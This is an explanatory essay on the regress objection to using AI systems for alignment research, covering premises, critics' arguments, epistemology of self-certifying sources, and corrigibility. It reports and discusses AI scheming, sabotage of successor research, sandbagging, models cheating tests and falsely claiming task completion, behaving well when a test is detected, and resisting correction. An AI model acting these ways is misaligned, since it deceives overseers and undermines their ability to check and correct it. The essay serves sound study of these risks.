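# The regress objection to automated alignment research

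## What automated alignment research is and why it raises a question of trust

Automated alignment research is the use of AI systems to study how to make AI systems act as people intend. An automated alignment researcher proposes experiments, runs them or judges their results with little human help. Several AI developers want to rely on such systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a progress report on how much of the company's research AI agents do, lists help with alignment as one reason to build an automated researcher. Critics who raise the regress objection, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and John Wentworth, doubt that the plan can get started, because it seems to need a trustworthy AI before anyone knows how to make one.

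An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. For example, if a developer asks an aligned model to test whether its successor lies, the model designs the most revealing test it can and reports a bad result even if nobody will reread the logs.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Some other definitions are narrower and cover only models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. A scheming model with the same job might leave out exactly the questions its successor would fail.

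Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability. For example, a model could find the experiment that would settle a question but submit a weaker one instead. Even a perfect reviewer has no defence against this, because a scheming AI can withhold research that the reviewer would have recognised as good, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*.

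Reward hacking is scoring well on the measure used for training or testing without doing the intended task. For example, an agent told to raise a model's score on an honesty test might train the model on the test's own questions. A model can do this without a hidden plan, so occasional reward hacking doesn't mean it is a schemer. Current models already reward hack. According to developers' figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues, on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are a stress test, so these are not rates for everyday work, but the behaviour does seem to get worse as tasks get harder, which is a concern for alignment research because it is hard.

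### The plan, one generation at a time

Bowkis and colleagues model AI development as a series of agents, each more capable than the one before. Many copies of generation N work with human researchers on techniques for aligning generation N+1. What comes out at the end is an overall safety assessment, an estimate from all the available evidence of

P(generation N+1 is not scheming | evidence).

The estimate has to be calibrated, meaning that among models given a 99% chance of not scheming, about 99 in 100 are in fact not scheming. It also has to be high. If it is, the developer deploys generation N+1, which then helps assess generation N+2, and so on up to systems far more capable than any person. The assessment could be a structured safety case, a risk report, or one person's judgement.

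For the chain to work, generation 0 must not be scheming. After that, the hope is that each step up in capability is small enough for generation N to manage the research that generation N+1 requires. In a footnote, Bowkis and colleagues add a requirement that matters a good deal for the objection. If generation N+1 is going to do alignment research itself, the assessment must show that it is not scheming and also estimate whether anyone will be able to judge its research well enough to reach a calibrated verdict on generation N+2.

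The division of labour shifts as N grows. Early on, people choose the targets and research directions and put together the overall assessment. Agents improve scores on measures that people have chosen, build test environments, and monitor other models for bad behaviour. Even this work involves judgement. An agent that searches a model for faults must decide which faults to look for, how to build a situation that might reveal them, and how to interpret what the model does. Later, the agents invent the measures, propose whole lines of research and draft the assessments, using concepts that may become less familiar. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human researchers at that stage to a funding body reviewing the results of a grant.

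The main reason to automate alignment research is time. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems speed up the development of still more capable systems; in the other, safe access to capable systems speeds up the work of handling the next ones safely. If the first loop starts while the second still depends on human researchers, who are slow and few, the humans will probably run out of time. Developers could also hold back on capabilities until the safety work catches up. Carlsmith considers this restraint extremely important but doubts that the world will manage a great deal of it. With only a little, he thinks, the outcome depends heavily on whether alignment research can be automated safely. He also notes that people expect AI to take over capabilities research gradually, rather than humans building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by hand, and he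 finds it natural to ask whether alignment research could be automated the same way.

He has in mind what Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, called a "minimum viable product" for alignment. An alignment MVP is an AI that safely does alignment research at or above the level of top human experts, without being a fully aligned superintelligence. People disagree about whether it would be easier to build than a fully aligned superintelligence.

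Using an alignment MVP also stops short of a hand-off, the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe and sound. The MVP's safety may still depend on people who supervise and evaluate it, and Carlsmith thinks this could in principle remain true of systems well above human level. Supervision need not slow everything down, because people could read the work as the system produces it and step in only when they find a problem. The distinction affects how much the regress objection can prove. Until the hand-off, human checking provides some of the assurance, so a developer can use an AI that it trusts only in part. After that, safety and soundness depend entirely on the AI's own trustworthiness.

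### How much of the research AI systems already do

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction, and more than 90% of the work was at that level or above. Anthropic found no area at AL5.

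Anthropic worked out the 26% figure from internal records such as Slack messages, and there is no standard method to compare it with. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, which is a small case of the problem the regress objection raises. The figure also covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, most of which is not alignment research. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the AI-driven part. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative, and computing power is a poor measure of safety research, some of which needs more human thought than machine time. Still, the estimates suggest that AI agents already do a fair amount of safety work at Anthropic, though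 they don't measure how much of it Claude leads.

OpenAI gave a similar account the same month. It judged that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which carries out clearly specified research under human direction, on tasks that may take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. But the agents still needed a lot of steering. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Here too an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, on tasks where it could establish the outcome. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI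 also conceded that it does "not yet know" how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, while keeping the systems aligned.

Both companies were reporting on themselves. An outside check followed in November, when METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, published its findings from eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Readers have to take much of this on METR's word. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had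 found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions by saying that the details could help others go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

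Days later, on 10 November, Anthropic went further than its earlier position. It amended its share prospectus to announce that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It based the decision on what it expected from future models. In its view, which it called uncertain, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, while agreeing that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

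So at least one company now faces the time pressure in Carlsmith's argument. Rodriguez argues that if each model helps to build the next one sooner, each round leaves less time to verify a model before it starts work on its successor. Humans already review only a small fraction of the work. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens and blocks about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human.

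As part of Anthropic's response to the time pressure, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would keep each new frontier model away from capabilities research for the first 14 days after its training. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, reports that the rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and criticises Anthropic for deciding for itself which research is exempt. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to let safety work get ahead. But it also allows a new model to start on alignment research during those 14 days, and alignment research is where a scheming model could do the most to mislead people about its successor.

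### Three ways to fail

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish three failures, the first of which is sabotage of that kind. If the original assessment was wrong and generation 0 was scheming, it can undermine the research on generation 1, and the damage carries over to later generations.

The plan can also fail because humans and generation N do their honest best and still cannot align generation N+1. Carlsmith lists some reasons this might happen, such as a shortage of good alignment research to use as training examples, or too little time, computing power or staff. The developer would at least know about this kind of failure and could decline to go on. Whether a company with competitors would decline depends on the company, not on whether its AI can be trusted.

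An agent that intends no harm can also make errors that nobody notices. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent writes an evaluation to catch scheming and saves it as scheming_test.py, where the model under test can see the file name. Human researchers would be unlikely to make that mistake, so they might not look for it. The tested model could recognize the test from the name and behave well, and the safety assessment would then count the result as evidence that the model is safe. In most sciences, later work would eventually expose the mistake, but here an overconfident assessment can lead to a misaligned model being deployed before anyone finds it.

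Sabotage and unnoticed error look alike to the developer, since both result in a convincing assessment of a model that is not safe. Proof that generation N is not scheming would rule out sabotage but not error, because an agent with no hidden objective can still produce work that pleases its reviewers but is wrong. The regress objection gets its force from the fact that alignment in the full sense requires more than the absence of scheming. The agent must also reliably do the research that people meant it to do, including the parts they cannot check.

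Developers can rely on what generation N reports about generation N+1 only if they already know that generation N is aligned. But they wanted generation N to work out how to align an AI system and how to tell whether one is aligned, so they cannot use its research to get their first aligned system.

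## The objection, premise by premise

With its premises numbered, the argument goes as follows.

1. A developer may rely on an AI's alignment research only if it can trust the AI.
2. It can trust the AI only if the AI is aligned and the developer knows this.
3. It can know this only if it already has the alignment research that it wanted from the AI.

So a developer may rely on an AI's alignment research only if the developer already has that research, in which case it did not need the AI.

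Let R stand for "the developer may rely on the AI's research", T for "the developer can trust the AI", K for "the AI is aligned and the developer knows it", and S for "the developer already has the research". The premises are R → T, T → K and K → S, which together give R → S. Equivalently, a developer that lacks the research may not rely on the AI to supply it. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise or show that a word changes meaning between premises.

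The argument only rules out research by AI as the way developers first achieve alignment. Even if it is sound, the AI could be aligned without anyone being in a position to know it. Human researchers could also solve the problem themselves, and AI systems could then take over the later work.

Premise 1 is plausible because a misaligned AI might sabotage the research or sandbag. Premise 2 includes the developer's knowledge because an aligned AI is of little use to a cautious developer who can't tell it from a schemer.

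Premise 3 is the least obvious. *The Problem*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, gives a reason to doubt that a developer can find out whether an AI is aligned just by watching what it does. If you give someone power in a board game while they know you are watching, you learn nothing about whether they would abuse great power. Likewise, tests in which an AI has no real chance to take over don't show what it would do if it had one. MIRI accepts that a good enough theory could connect an AI's behaviour in training with its behaviour afterwards. But developing that theory would itself be alignment research, and MIRI thinks the field is nowhere near having it.

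MIRI is writing about superintelligence here. A supervised research assistant on a company's own servers has far fewer opportunities than a superintelligence would, so tests can come closer to the conditions in which it will work. For such an assistant, premise 3 needs more support than the board-game comparison provides.

### Yudkowsky's answer on Bankless

In a 2023 audience Q&A on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, co-host Ryan Sean Adams asked Yudkowsky whether people could get a reasonably intelligent, maybe almost superintelligent, AI to explain how to fix the alignment problem. According to *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A* (2023), Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence would know the answer, and he imagined a powerful being from a distant part of the universe paying it to answer correctly. But he said that if the superintelligence simply wanted to answer, its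 developers must already have solved alignment, so asking it "reduces the problem of solving alignment to the problem of solving alignment".

In imagining the payment, Yudkowsky concedes that an AI that doesn't care about people could still give them a correct answer if it had a strong enough reason to. He didn't offer this as a plan, and nobody on Earth could make such a payment. Still, the example separates the correctness of research from the motives of the researcher, and people who deny premise 1 want to use that separation.

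Adams had also asked about an AI that might fall short of superintelligence, while Yudkowsky's reply began with a superintelligent one. The reduction is convincing for a superintelligence but needs a further argument for a weaker system, because aligning the assistant might be much easier than solving the problem it will work on.

Yudkowsky also thinks alignment is one of the hardest tasks to align an AI on, because the AI has to think about AI technology, human beings and intelligent adversaries at once. If he could get an AI to help with anything, he would choose something narrower, such as nanotechnology, that might stop the next developer's AI from destroying the world. He asked how anyone would tell whether the AI was lying about alignment, and said that a claim about the tensile strength of sapphire is easier to check.

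Only the first of these points is about circularity. The others are about how hard the work is to do and to check. A good reply to one point may not answer the others, so it helps to consider each version of the objection separately.

### The circle and the regress

In the simplest version, the AI vouches for itself. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to determine whether a man is honest by asking him, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts. An honest man and a liar would both say yes. No serious developer would check a model's alignment just by asking it, but the same circularity can be harder to spot. Suppose a model invents a method for detecting hidden objectives, the developer applies the method to that model, and the model passes. The result looks like evidence that the model has no hidden objective, but a model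 that had one could have invented a method that overlooks it.

Evidence from another source breaks the circle. But if that source is a second AI, the developer needs a reason to trust it too, which may require a third, and this is how the regress begins. Since there are finitely many AI systems, the chain must either loop back or end with a system that people assessed without help from an AI they already trusted. In practice, then, the developer needs such a system as a starting point. If people can align generation 0 themselves, and can tell that they have, premise 3 is false of generation 0 and the regress stops there. It isn't enough for generation 0 to be too weak to do harm, because a harmless model can still have aims that distort its research.

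Wentworth has compared plans in which one AI oversees another, or helps to design it, to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. He thinks such plans are brittle because something unforeseen will go wrong, and the developers won't be able to recover, since they needed AI help to notice the problems. He argues that if they had a better way to detect misalignment in the new model, they would already have used it on the model that built the new one.

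The argument is weaker if the older model is easier to examine than the new one. A method for examining models might work on generation N but fail on generation N+1, and developers would then have good reason to trust generation N when they need its help with N+1. Wentworth also concedes that he would be much more optimistic if alignment had a theory as solid as the one behind error-correcting codes, which let engineers store data reliably on unreliable hardware, but he objects that nobody has such a theory for AI.

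### The dilemma of capability

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares centre their case on a different argument. They argue that a merely human-level AI could not solve the alignment problem, and would tell its developers so if it were honest (p. 190). Solving it, they say, would take an AI that surpasses humanity's geniuses, but nobody should build such an AI, or could trust it, before solving alignment.

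Let *a* be the lowest level of capability at which an AI could solve the problem, and *b* the highest level at which people could trust an AI before the problem is solved. The plan needs an AI whose capability *c* satisfies *a* ≤ *c* ≤ *b*. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that *b* is lower than *a*, which would mean that no such *c* exists. Their claim is an estimate of two quantities, so it is not circular, but it could be wrong.

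*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a supplement on the book's website, explains why Yudkowsky and Soares put *a* so high. When people work on the problem directly, the solutions they discuss tend to require a much better understanding of intelligence and how to craft it. Human scientists have made only a little progress on that in seventy years. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any AI that could develop this understanding would be smart enough to be strategic and deceptive, so they put *b* lower.

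MIRI gives a more general reason to think that research ability and danger rise together. Solving problems over a long period requires a system to anticipate obstacles, adapt its plans and persist, which MIRI regards as essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its tactics whenever an opponent interferes but never stops trying to win. An AI that could carry out a years-long research programme would need the same persistence, and if it had the wrong goal, it would treat human attempts to correct it as obstacles. MIRI therefore calls it unsound to plan on using unaligned AIs to align superintelligence.

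One weakness of the dilemma is that it puts all abilities on a single scale. MIRI expects weak AIs to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. An AI could therefore be very good at designing experiments but poor at keeping a secret plan consistent across thousands of conversations. If so, *a* and *b* measure different abilities, and there may be a gap between them, at least for a while. MIRI expects strong AIs to fall well outside the human range, so it presumably doubts that the gap would last.

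The value of *a* also depends on the task. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind an AI that works out how to align a superintelligence. Under the generational plan, generation 0 only has to help align a slightly more capable successor, which should take less ability. But for the plan to end with an aligned superintelligence, some later generation will have to do the harder work, and *b* will have to rise by then.

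### The buyer's competence

The remaining version would be a problem even if the AI meant well. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent. The expert explains that this is impossible, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks people who outsource intellectual work they couldn't do themselves usually end up in the client's position. He thinks the client's ignorance is the main obstacle to success, and that people who ask an AI to solve alignment would be very ignorant clients.

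Wentworth's own example involves no deception. Someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of an action the model has just proposed. The model answers with the text that would probably follow such a question on the internet. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Their boss then trusts the answer, and nobody notices that it has no particular connection to whether the action is a good idea. Wentworth guesses that this mistake would be obvious to at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment to AI, and he expects the real mistakes to be subtler.

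He then argues that the problem is worse for two reasons. First, a client needs some expertise to recognise an expert. When developers train a model on human ratings, for instance, raters who can't distinguish expert work on alignment from confident nonsense can't reliably reward the expert work. Second, trial and error can't help a client who doesn't realise that anything has gone wrong. The scheming test with the telltale file name, described earlier, is a small mistake of this kind.

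A better interface between the user and the model might prevent some errors, but its designer would need to know which errors to prevent. So Wentworth recommends that people who hope to outsource the alignment problem learn more about it themselves, especially the difficult parts that concern AI much smarter than humans. He expects even partial understanding to help.

Wentworth's remedy is for people to acquire expertise before they delegate the work. They can do this gradually and without first having an aligned AI, so the buyer's problem isn't circular. He doesn't say how much expertise would be enough, and he doubts that anyone will become a proper expert soon. Commenters on the essay objected that people routinely and successfully outsource work they couldn't do themselves. This objection applies to delegating to human researchers as well as to AI.

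In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can't tell correct solutions to the alignment problem from incorrect ones, or honest ones from traps. If reviewers reject every proposal in which they find a flaw, the AI can keep producing more until one is so complicated that they accept it without seeing its flaws. As evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the field can't reliably distinguish good plans from bad ones even now, when the proposers are human, nobody is trying to deceive anyone, and there are years to think. Their evidence is partly their own low opinion of other people's plans, so it won't persuade readers who rate those plans more highly.

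### The gauge that certifies itself

A similar circle appears in the philosophy of knowledge, where people have argued for centuries about whether a source of belief can provide evidence of its own reliability. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gives a modern example in which a driver, Roxanne, believes what her car's working fuel gauge shows, although she doesn't know that it is reliable. When the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full. She also sees that the gauge reads "full", so she concludes that the gauge was right that time. After many such readings, she infers from the gauge's perfect record that it is reliable, without ever having looked in the tank. Philosophers call this bootstrapping.

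Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of evidence on a probability, shows what is wrong:

odds that the gauge works, given the record = odds before × P(record | it works) / P(record | it is broken).

Roxanne's procedure would yield a perfect record in either case. Both probabilities on the right are 1, so the odds don't change. A developer is in the same position if its model would pass the model's own alignment test whether or not it was aligned.

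An independent test, by contrast, can give a developer some confidence without a complete solution to alignment, provided that the result depends on whether the model is aligned. Suppose the developer starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the model is aligned, and that an aligned model always passes the test while a misaligned one passes half the time. A pass then raises the odds to 18 to 1, or from 90% to about 95%. These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody knows how often a capable schemer would pass a real test.

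Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Since the gauge works, each of Roxanne's steps is reliable, and the theory seems to let her learn from them that the gauge works. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stewart Cohen traced the trouble to theories that reject what he called KR, the principle that a source can give someone knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable. KR is close to the first two premises of the regress objection, with the AI as the source.

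KR doesn't specify which knowledge must come first, so someone could learn that a source is reliable at the same time as learning things from it. Ruling that out requires a stronger principle, that we must know a source is reliable before we can learn anything from it. This stronger principle leads to the problem of the criterion, an ancient sceptical puzzle. We can accept a source's claims only if we first know it is reliable, and we can know it is reliable only if we first know that some of its claims are true. If we use a second source to check the first, we must first know that the second is reliable, and so on.

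The regress objection needs the stronger principle too, because of the word "already" in premise 3. A supporter of automated research might reply that confidence in the AI and confidence in its findings can grow together. That isn't a good reply if the two support only each other, since Roxanne could say the same of her procedure. It is a better reply if outside evidence keeps coming in for both.

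William Alston, who named epistemic circularity, was more tolerant of it. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) considers someone who tries to show that sense perception is reliable by checking many perceptual beliefs, such as the belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. The obvious way to check is to look, and using a camera still requires somebody to look at the photograph. Suppose that 97% of the beliefs turn out to be true. Inferring from this that perception is reliable isn't circular in the ordinary logical sense, because the conclusion isn't one of the premises. But nobody could accept the premises without relying on perception in practice.

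Alston argues that such an argument can still justify its conclusion, as long as perceptual beliefs can be justified before anyone has shown that perception is reliable. He defends that possibility with a regress of his own. If good perceptual conditions justify a belief only when one also has a justified belief that those conditions are reliable, then the enlarged set of conditions needs the same backing, and so on forever. He says we have to stop somewhere, and asks why we shouldn't stop at the outset.

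This is a problem for anyone who bases premise 2 on a general rule that we must know a source to be reliable before we use it. If the rule applied to every source, it would forbid us to use our eyes. Supporters of the objection need a reason to apply it to AI in particular, and they can point out that developers have grounds to doubt current models, which cheat on some tasks and misreport what they have done. According to the encyclopedia, once someone has grounds to doubt a source, circular arguments can't remove the doubt. Alston himself grants that a circular argument can't rationally persuade a person who truly doubts the source.

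Perception is also a special case. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability draws on that source, and he finds it plausible that perception is basic. An AI is not. People can rerun its code and test its predictions without relying on its own assessment, just as Roxanne could check her fuel gauge by adding a measured amount of fuel and seeing whether the needle moved correctly. Unlike a fuel gauge, a scheming model may behave better when it detects a test.

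Alston later defended relying on perception as practically rational, partly using the common argument that nobody can suspend all belief. That argument isn't available to AI developers, who can decide not to use an AI's research, even if competitors make that decision difficult.

In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp (2013) argue that a blanket ban on bootstrapping is unwarranted and that fairly modest restrictions are enough to block the argument against reliabilism. For AI, an obvious restriction would be to count a model's contribution to its own assessment only if the result could have gone against the model. This would exclude a test that the model designed for itself and passed, but the developer could still use the model's ideas for tests that other people build and run.

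### Two meanings of trust

Premises 1 and 2 connect only if "trust" means the same thing in both. The word has at least two everyday meanings, and each makes one of the premises doubtful.

| What "trust" means | Premise 1: relying on the research requires trust | Premise 2: trust requires known alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Having good enough grounds to use this piece of research | True almost by definition | Doubtful, because checks on the work might supply the grounds |
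| Being ready to leave the AI unchecked on work that matters | Doubtful, because a developer can use results that it has checked | Plausible |

Suppose an AI produces a mathematical proof and a simple, well-tested program verifies every step. The developer has good grounds to use the proof, so it trusts the AI in the first sense for this purpose, though it may not be willing to leave the AI unchecked on anything. If someone accepts premise 1 in the first sense and premise 2 in the second, both premises may seem true, but the conclusion doesn't follow because they use "trust" to mean different things.

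The objection's supporters can repair this for part of the research. If nobody can check a piece of an AI's work, the only good reasons to use it are reasons to trust the AI without checks. The two senses are then equivalent, and the argument succeeds if premise 3 is also true. How much the objection proves therefore depends on how much alignment research falls into this class, and a developer that goes as far as a hand-off puts all of it in this class.

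The meaning of "alignment research" can shift in the same way in premise 3. The research needed to verify that a modest assistant is aligned may be a small part of the research needed to align a superintelligence. If people can do that small part themselves, they can know that the assistant is aligned before they have most of the research they want from it.

### Which premise each reply denies

The proposal to check the results without trusting their author denies premise 1. It deals with the circle and the regress wherever the checking works, but it still faces the buyer's problem, because the checker has to be competent. Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided, is meant to extend the same reply to harder research. But if those systems need to be trustworthy, part of the regress returns.

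One reply to premise 3 is that weaker supervisors can train stronger models. If a strong model can learn its supervisors' intent from their imperfect labels, people might produce an aligned researcher before they know how to solve alignment in general. This would answer only half of the premise, because the developer would still need to find out whether the model was aligned.

People who want to extend trust one generation at a time can accept premises 1 and 2. They deny that the research needed to assess generation N is the same as the research they want generation N to do, which is about generation N+1. Critics who point out that developers also don't fully know their human researchers' motives are attacking premise 2, by arguing that it would forbid too much.

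Leike's alignment MVP also challenges premise 2, since a developer could trust it with research without knowing that it would pursue the right aims in every situation. In terms of the capability dilemma, defenders of the MVP are betting that *a* is no higher than *b*, at least for the research developers need first.

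## Whether a trustworthy research assistant is easier to build than a fully aligned AI

According to premise 2, a developer can trust an AI only if the AI is aligned and the developer knows this. That requirement seems too strict for a research assistant. An AI that would behave badly if it ran a government might still do good work on detecting hidden objectives. A developer who wants only that work might settle for a weaker property, such as honesty about experimental results.

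Requiring only some property P that is weaker than full alignment doesn't automatically end the regress. Premise 2 becomes "the developer can trust the AI only if the AI has P and the developer knows this", and a critic can change premise 3 to "the developer can know that the AI has P only if the developer already has the research it wanted from the AI". So P must be strong enough to make the research worth relying on, and people must be able to find out on their own whether an AI has it. Many properties meet one condition, but few clearly meet both.

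### The more modest goal

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) says he used to picture a once-and-for-all solution to alignment, but that the rise of language models changed his mind. He now thinks people only have to build an automated researcher that makes alignment progress faster than they can, and that it can then help with the hardest parts.

A model built to help with alignment research needs to be aligned only well enough for that job. It can fail to report flaws it detects in a proposal, provided people have another way to find them. It can be worse than humans in most fields, and developers might deliberately damage its knowledge of some subjects as a precaution. It doesn't need an internet connection, permission to run arbitrary code, goals of its own or memory that lasts between tasks. It can also be expensive to run, since it doesn't have to compete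 in a market.

Leike's condition is that developers still mistrust the model and discard whatever they can't rigorously evaluate. The goal would be much less modest without this condition. A slightly dishonest model mostly wastes developers' time if they follow it, but otherwise whatever the model left out can mislead them about the next system. Leike says that alignment research by AI needs especially close scrutiny because it shapes the next generation of systems and so gives an AI a route to power over people.

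Some of Leike's restrictions no longer describe the research agents that companies use. An agent that does most of an experiment from a high-level prompt has to write and run code. Leike foresaw part of this. He granted that day-to-day alignment work is mostly normal machine-learning research, such as looking at data, writing code and training models, so automating most of it means building a general-purpose machine-learning researcher. Such a system would still be far short of superintelligence, but it would also be far from the narrow, sealed-off system that makes the goal look modest.

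### Why the assistant can't be the harder of the two

Carlsmith has an argument that building an alignment MVP is at least no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. Let *A* be the set of possible aligned superintelligences and *M* the set of possible alignment MVPs. An aligned superintelligence could safely do alignment research as well as the top human experts, so everything in *A* is also in *M*. It follows that

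difficulty of the easiest system in *M* ≤ difficulty of the easiest system in *A*.

The same reasoning works if "difficulty" includes the difficulty of knowing that one has succeeded. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, they could also build an MVP. It may also be that they can build only the MVP by themselves and then need its help for the rest.

The inequality is secure, but it would hold even if both projects were hopeless. Carlsmith's further claim that an MVP is much easier matters more, and he acknowledges that people can dispute it. They might think that nearly all the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence already arises in getting top-human-level alignment research safely. He doubts this because he expects superintelligent abilities to create many problems of their own. But that only suggests that the superintelligence is harder than the MVP,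 while the regress objection depends on whether the MVP is easy enough for people to build without already having one.

Carlsmith sees a risk of circularity. Building an MVP might require a lot of conceptual research, which people have to evaluate by thinking about it rather than by experiment or formal proof. If it required more than people could do, they would need AI help before they had an MVP to provide it. He is cautiously optimistic that it won't require that much, and that the main requirement is much more empirical work of the kind researchers already do. He compares this to physics, where people might build an AI that automates the research without first making much progress in physics themselves.

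The comparison fits ability better than trust. Experiments would show whether a physics AI was any good, but people may need the kind of judgement they hoped to automate to tell whether an alignment researcher is any good. Carlsmith concedes some of this in saying that a safety case for an MVP is partly a conceptual project, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He thinks people could do that much without much AI help.

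He also suspects that many critics accept AI help in principle but think a workable MVP requires human researchers to make more progress on alignment than supporters of automation plan for. If he is right, the two sides disagree about how much alignment work humans must do, and one way to estimate this is to look at the particular properties an assistant might have.

### Honesty and good judgement

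An honest assistant reports what it did, what it found and how sure it is. Honesty would remove much of the fear of sabotage, since a scheming model has to conceal its aim. Developers can also test honesty, at least partly, by comparing the assistant's reports with the records of what it did.

The value of a truthful assistant depends on what people ask it. The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen, in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), imagines an AI that has a fairly strong desire to be truthful but would rather do something other than help its developers. It wouldn't look for flaws in itself, but it would answer truthfully about any it had noticed. The developers would have to think of the right questions and work out what to do with the answers, so they would still have much of what Wentworth calls the client's ignorance.

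An honest AI with no bad intentions can still be overconfident, as Hua points out in *Tim Hua's Shortform*. It might help build a superintelligence, or propose a new institution, that seems safe but turns out to be disastrous. Hua considers overconfidence a more natural trait for an AI to end up with than full-blown deceptive scheming, and favours training AI systems to be truth-seeking, with forecasting as a possible benchmark. Joshua Clymer, who has written about when developers could trust AI systems enough to replace human researchers, also proposes training for truth-seeking.

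A truth-seeking AI tries to make its beliefs fit the evidence before it reports them, which honesty alone doesn't require. Developers can measure this on questions that can be settled, for example by asking for predictions of experimental results and then running the experiments. But as Bowkis and colleagues note, developers can't safely give a new model real power to find out whether the model would abuse it. Good forecasts of ordinary experiments are some evidence that an AI would judge that question well too, though nobody knows how strong that evidence is. Truth-seeking also doesn't guarantee honesty, since an AI could work out the truth and keep it to itself.

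### Corrigibility and the basin of attraction

The best-known candidate for a property less demanding than full alignment is corrigibility. In *Corrigibility* (2017), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI corrigible if it helps its overseers find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control. People often use the word more narrowly to describe an AI that lets its overseers switch it off.

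Christiano claims that corrigibility forms a "broad basin of attraction". A corrigible AI with only a rough idea of what its overseer wants would still realise that the overseer would like that idea to get better, so it would help to improve it. AI systems that start with different small errors would therefore all move towards the same good result, and developers would only have to get close enough at the start. Separately, he expects this tendency to carry over to the successors that a corrigible AI designs.

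He also explains why getting close enough might be easy for an AI that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. Such an AI turns off when the overseer presses the off button because the overseer evidently prefers that. It doesn't need an accurate model of human values to predict that people don't want it to lie to them. He contrasts this with an AI that pursues its own version of the overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only as a means to them. If its version is slightly wrong, it has a reason to resist correction, and it and the overseer become adversaries.

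If Christiano is right, premise 2 requires too much precision. It also requires knowledge, and he claims less about this. His argument mostly concerns situations like those in training. He grants that learned corrigibility, like anything else an AI learns, can fail in unfamiliar situations, so corrigibility does not protect against that kind of failure. He thought in 2017 that people could already write code that was reasonably likely to solve the problem, "though not knowably". A broad basin raises the chance that a developer's AI is inside it, but the developer still has to find out whether it is.

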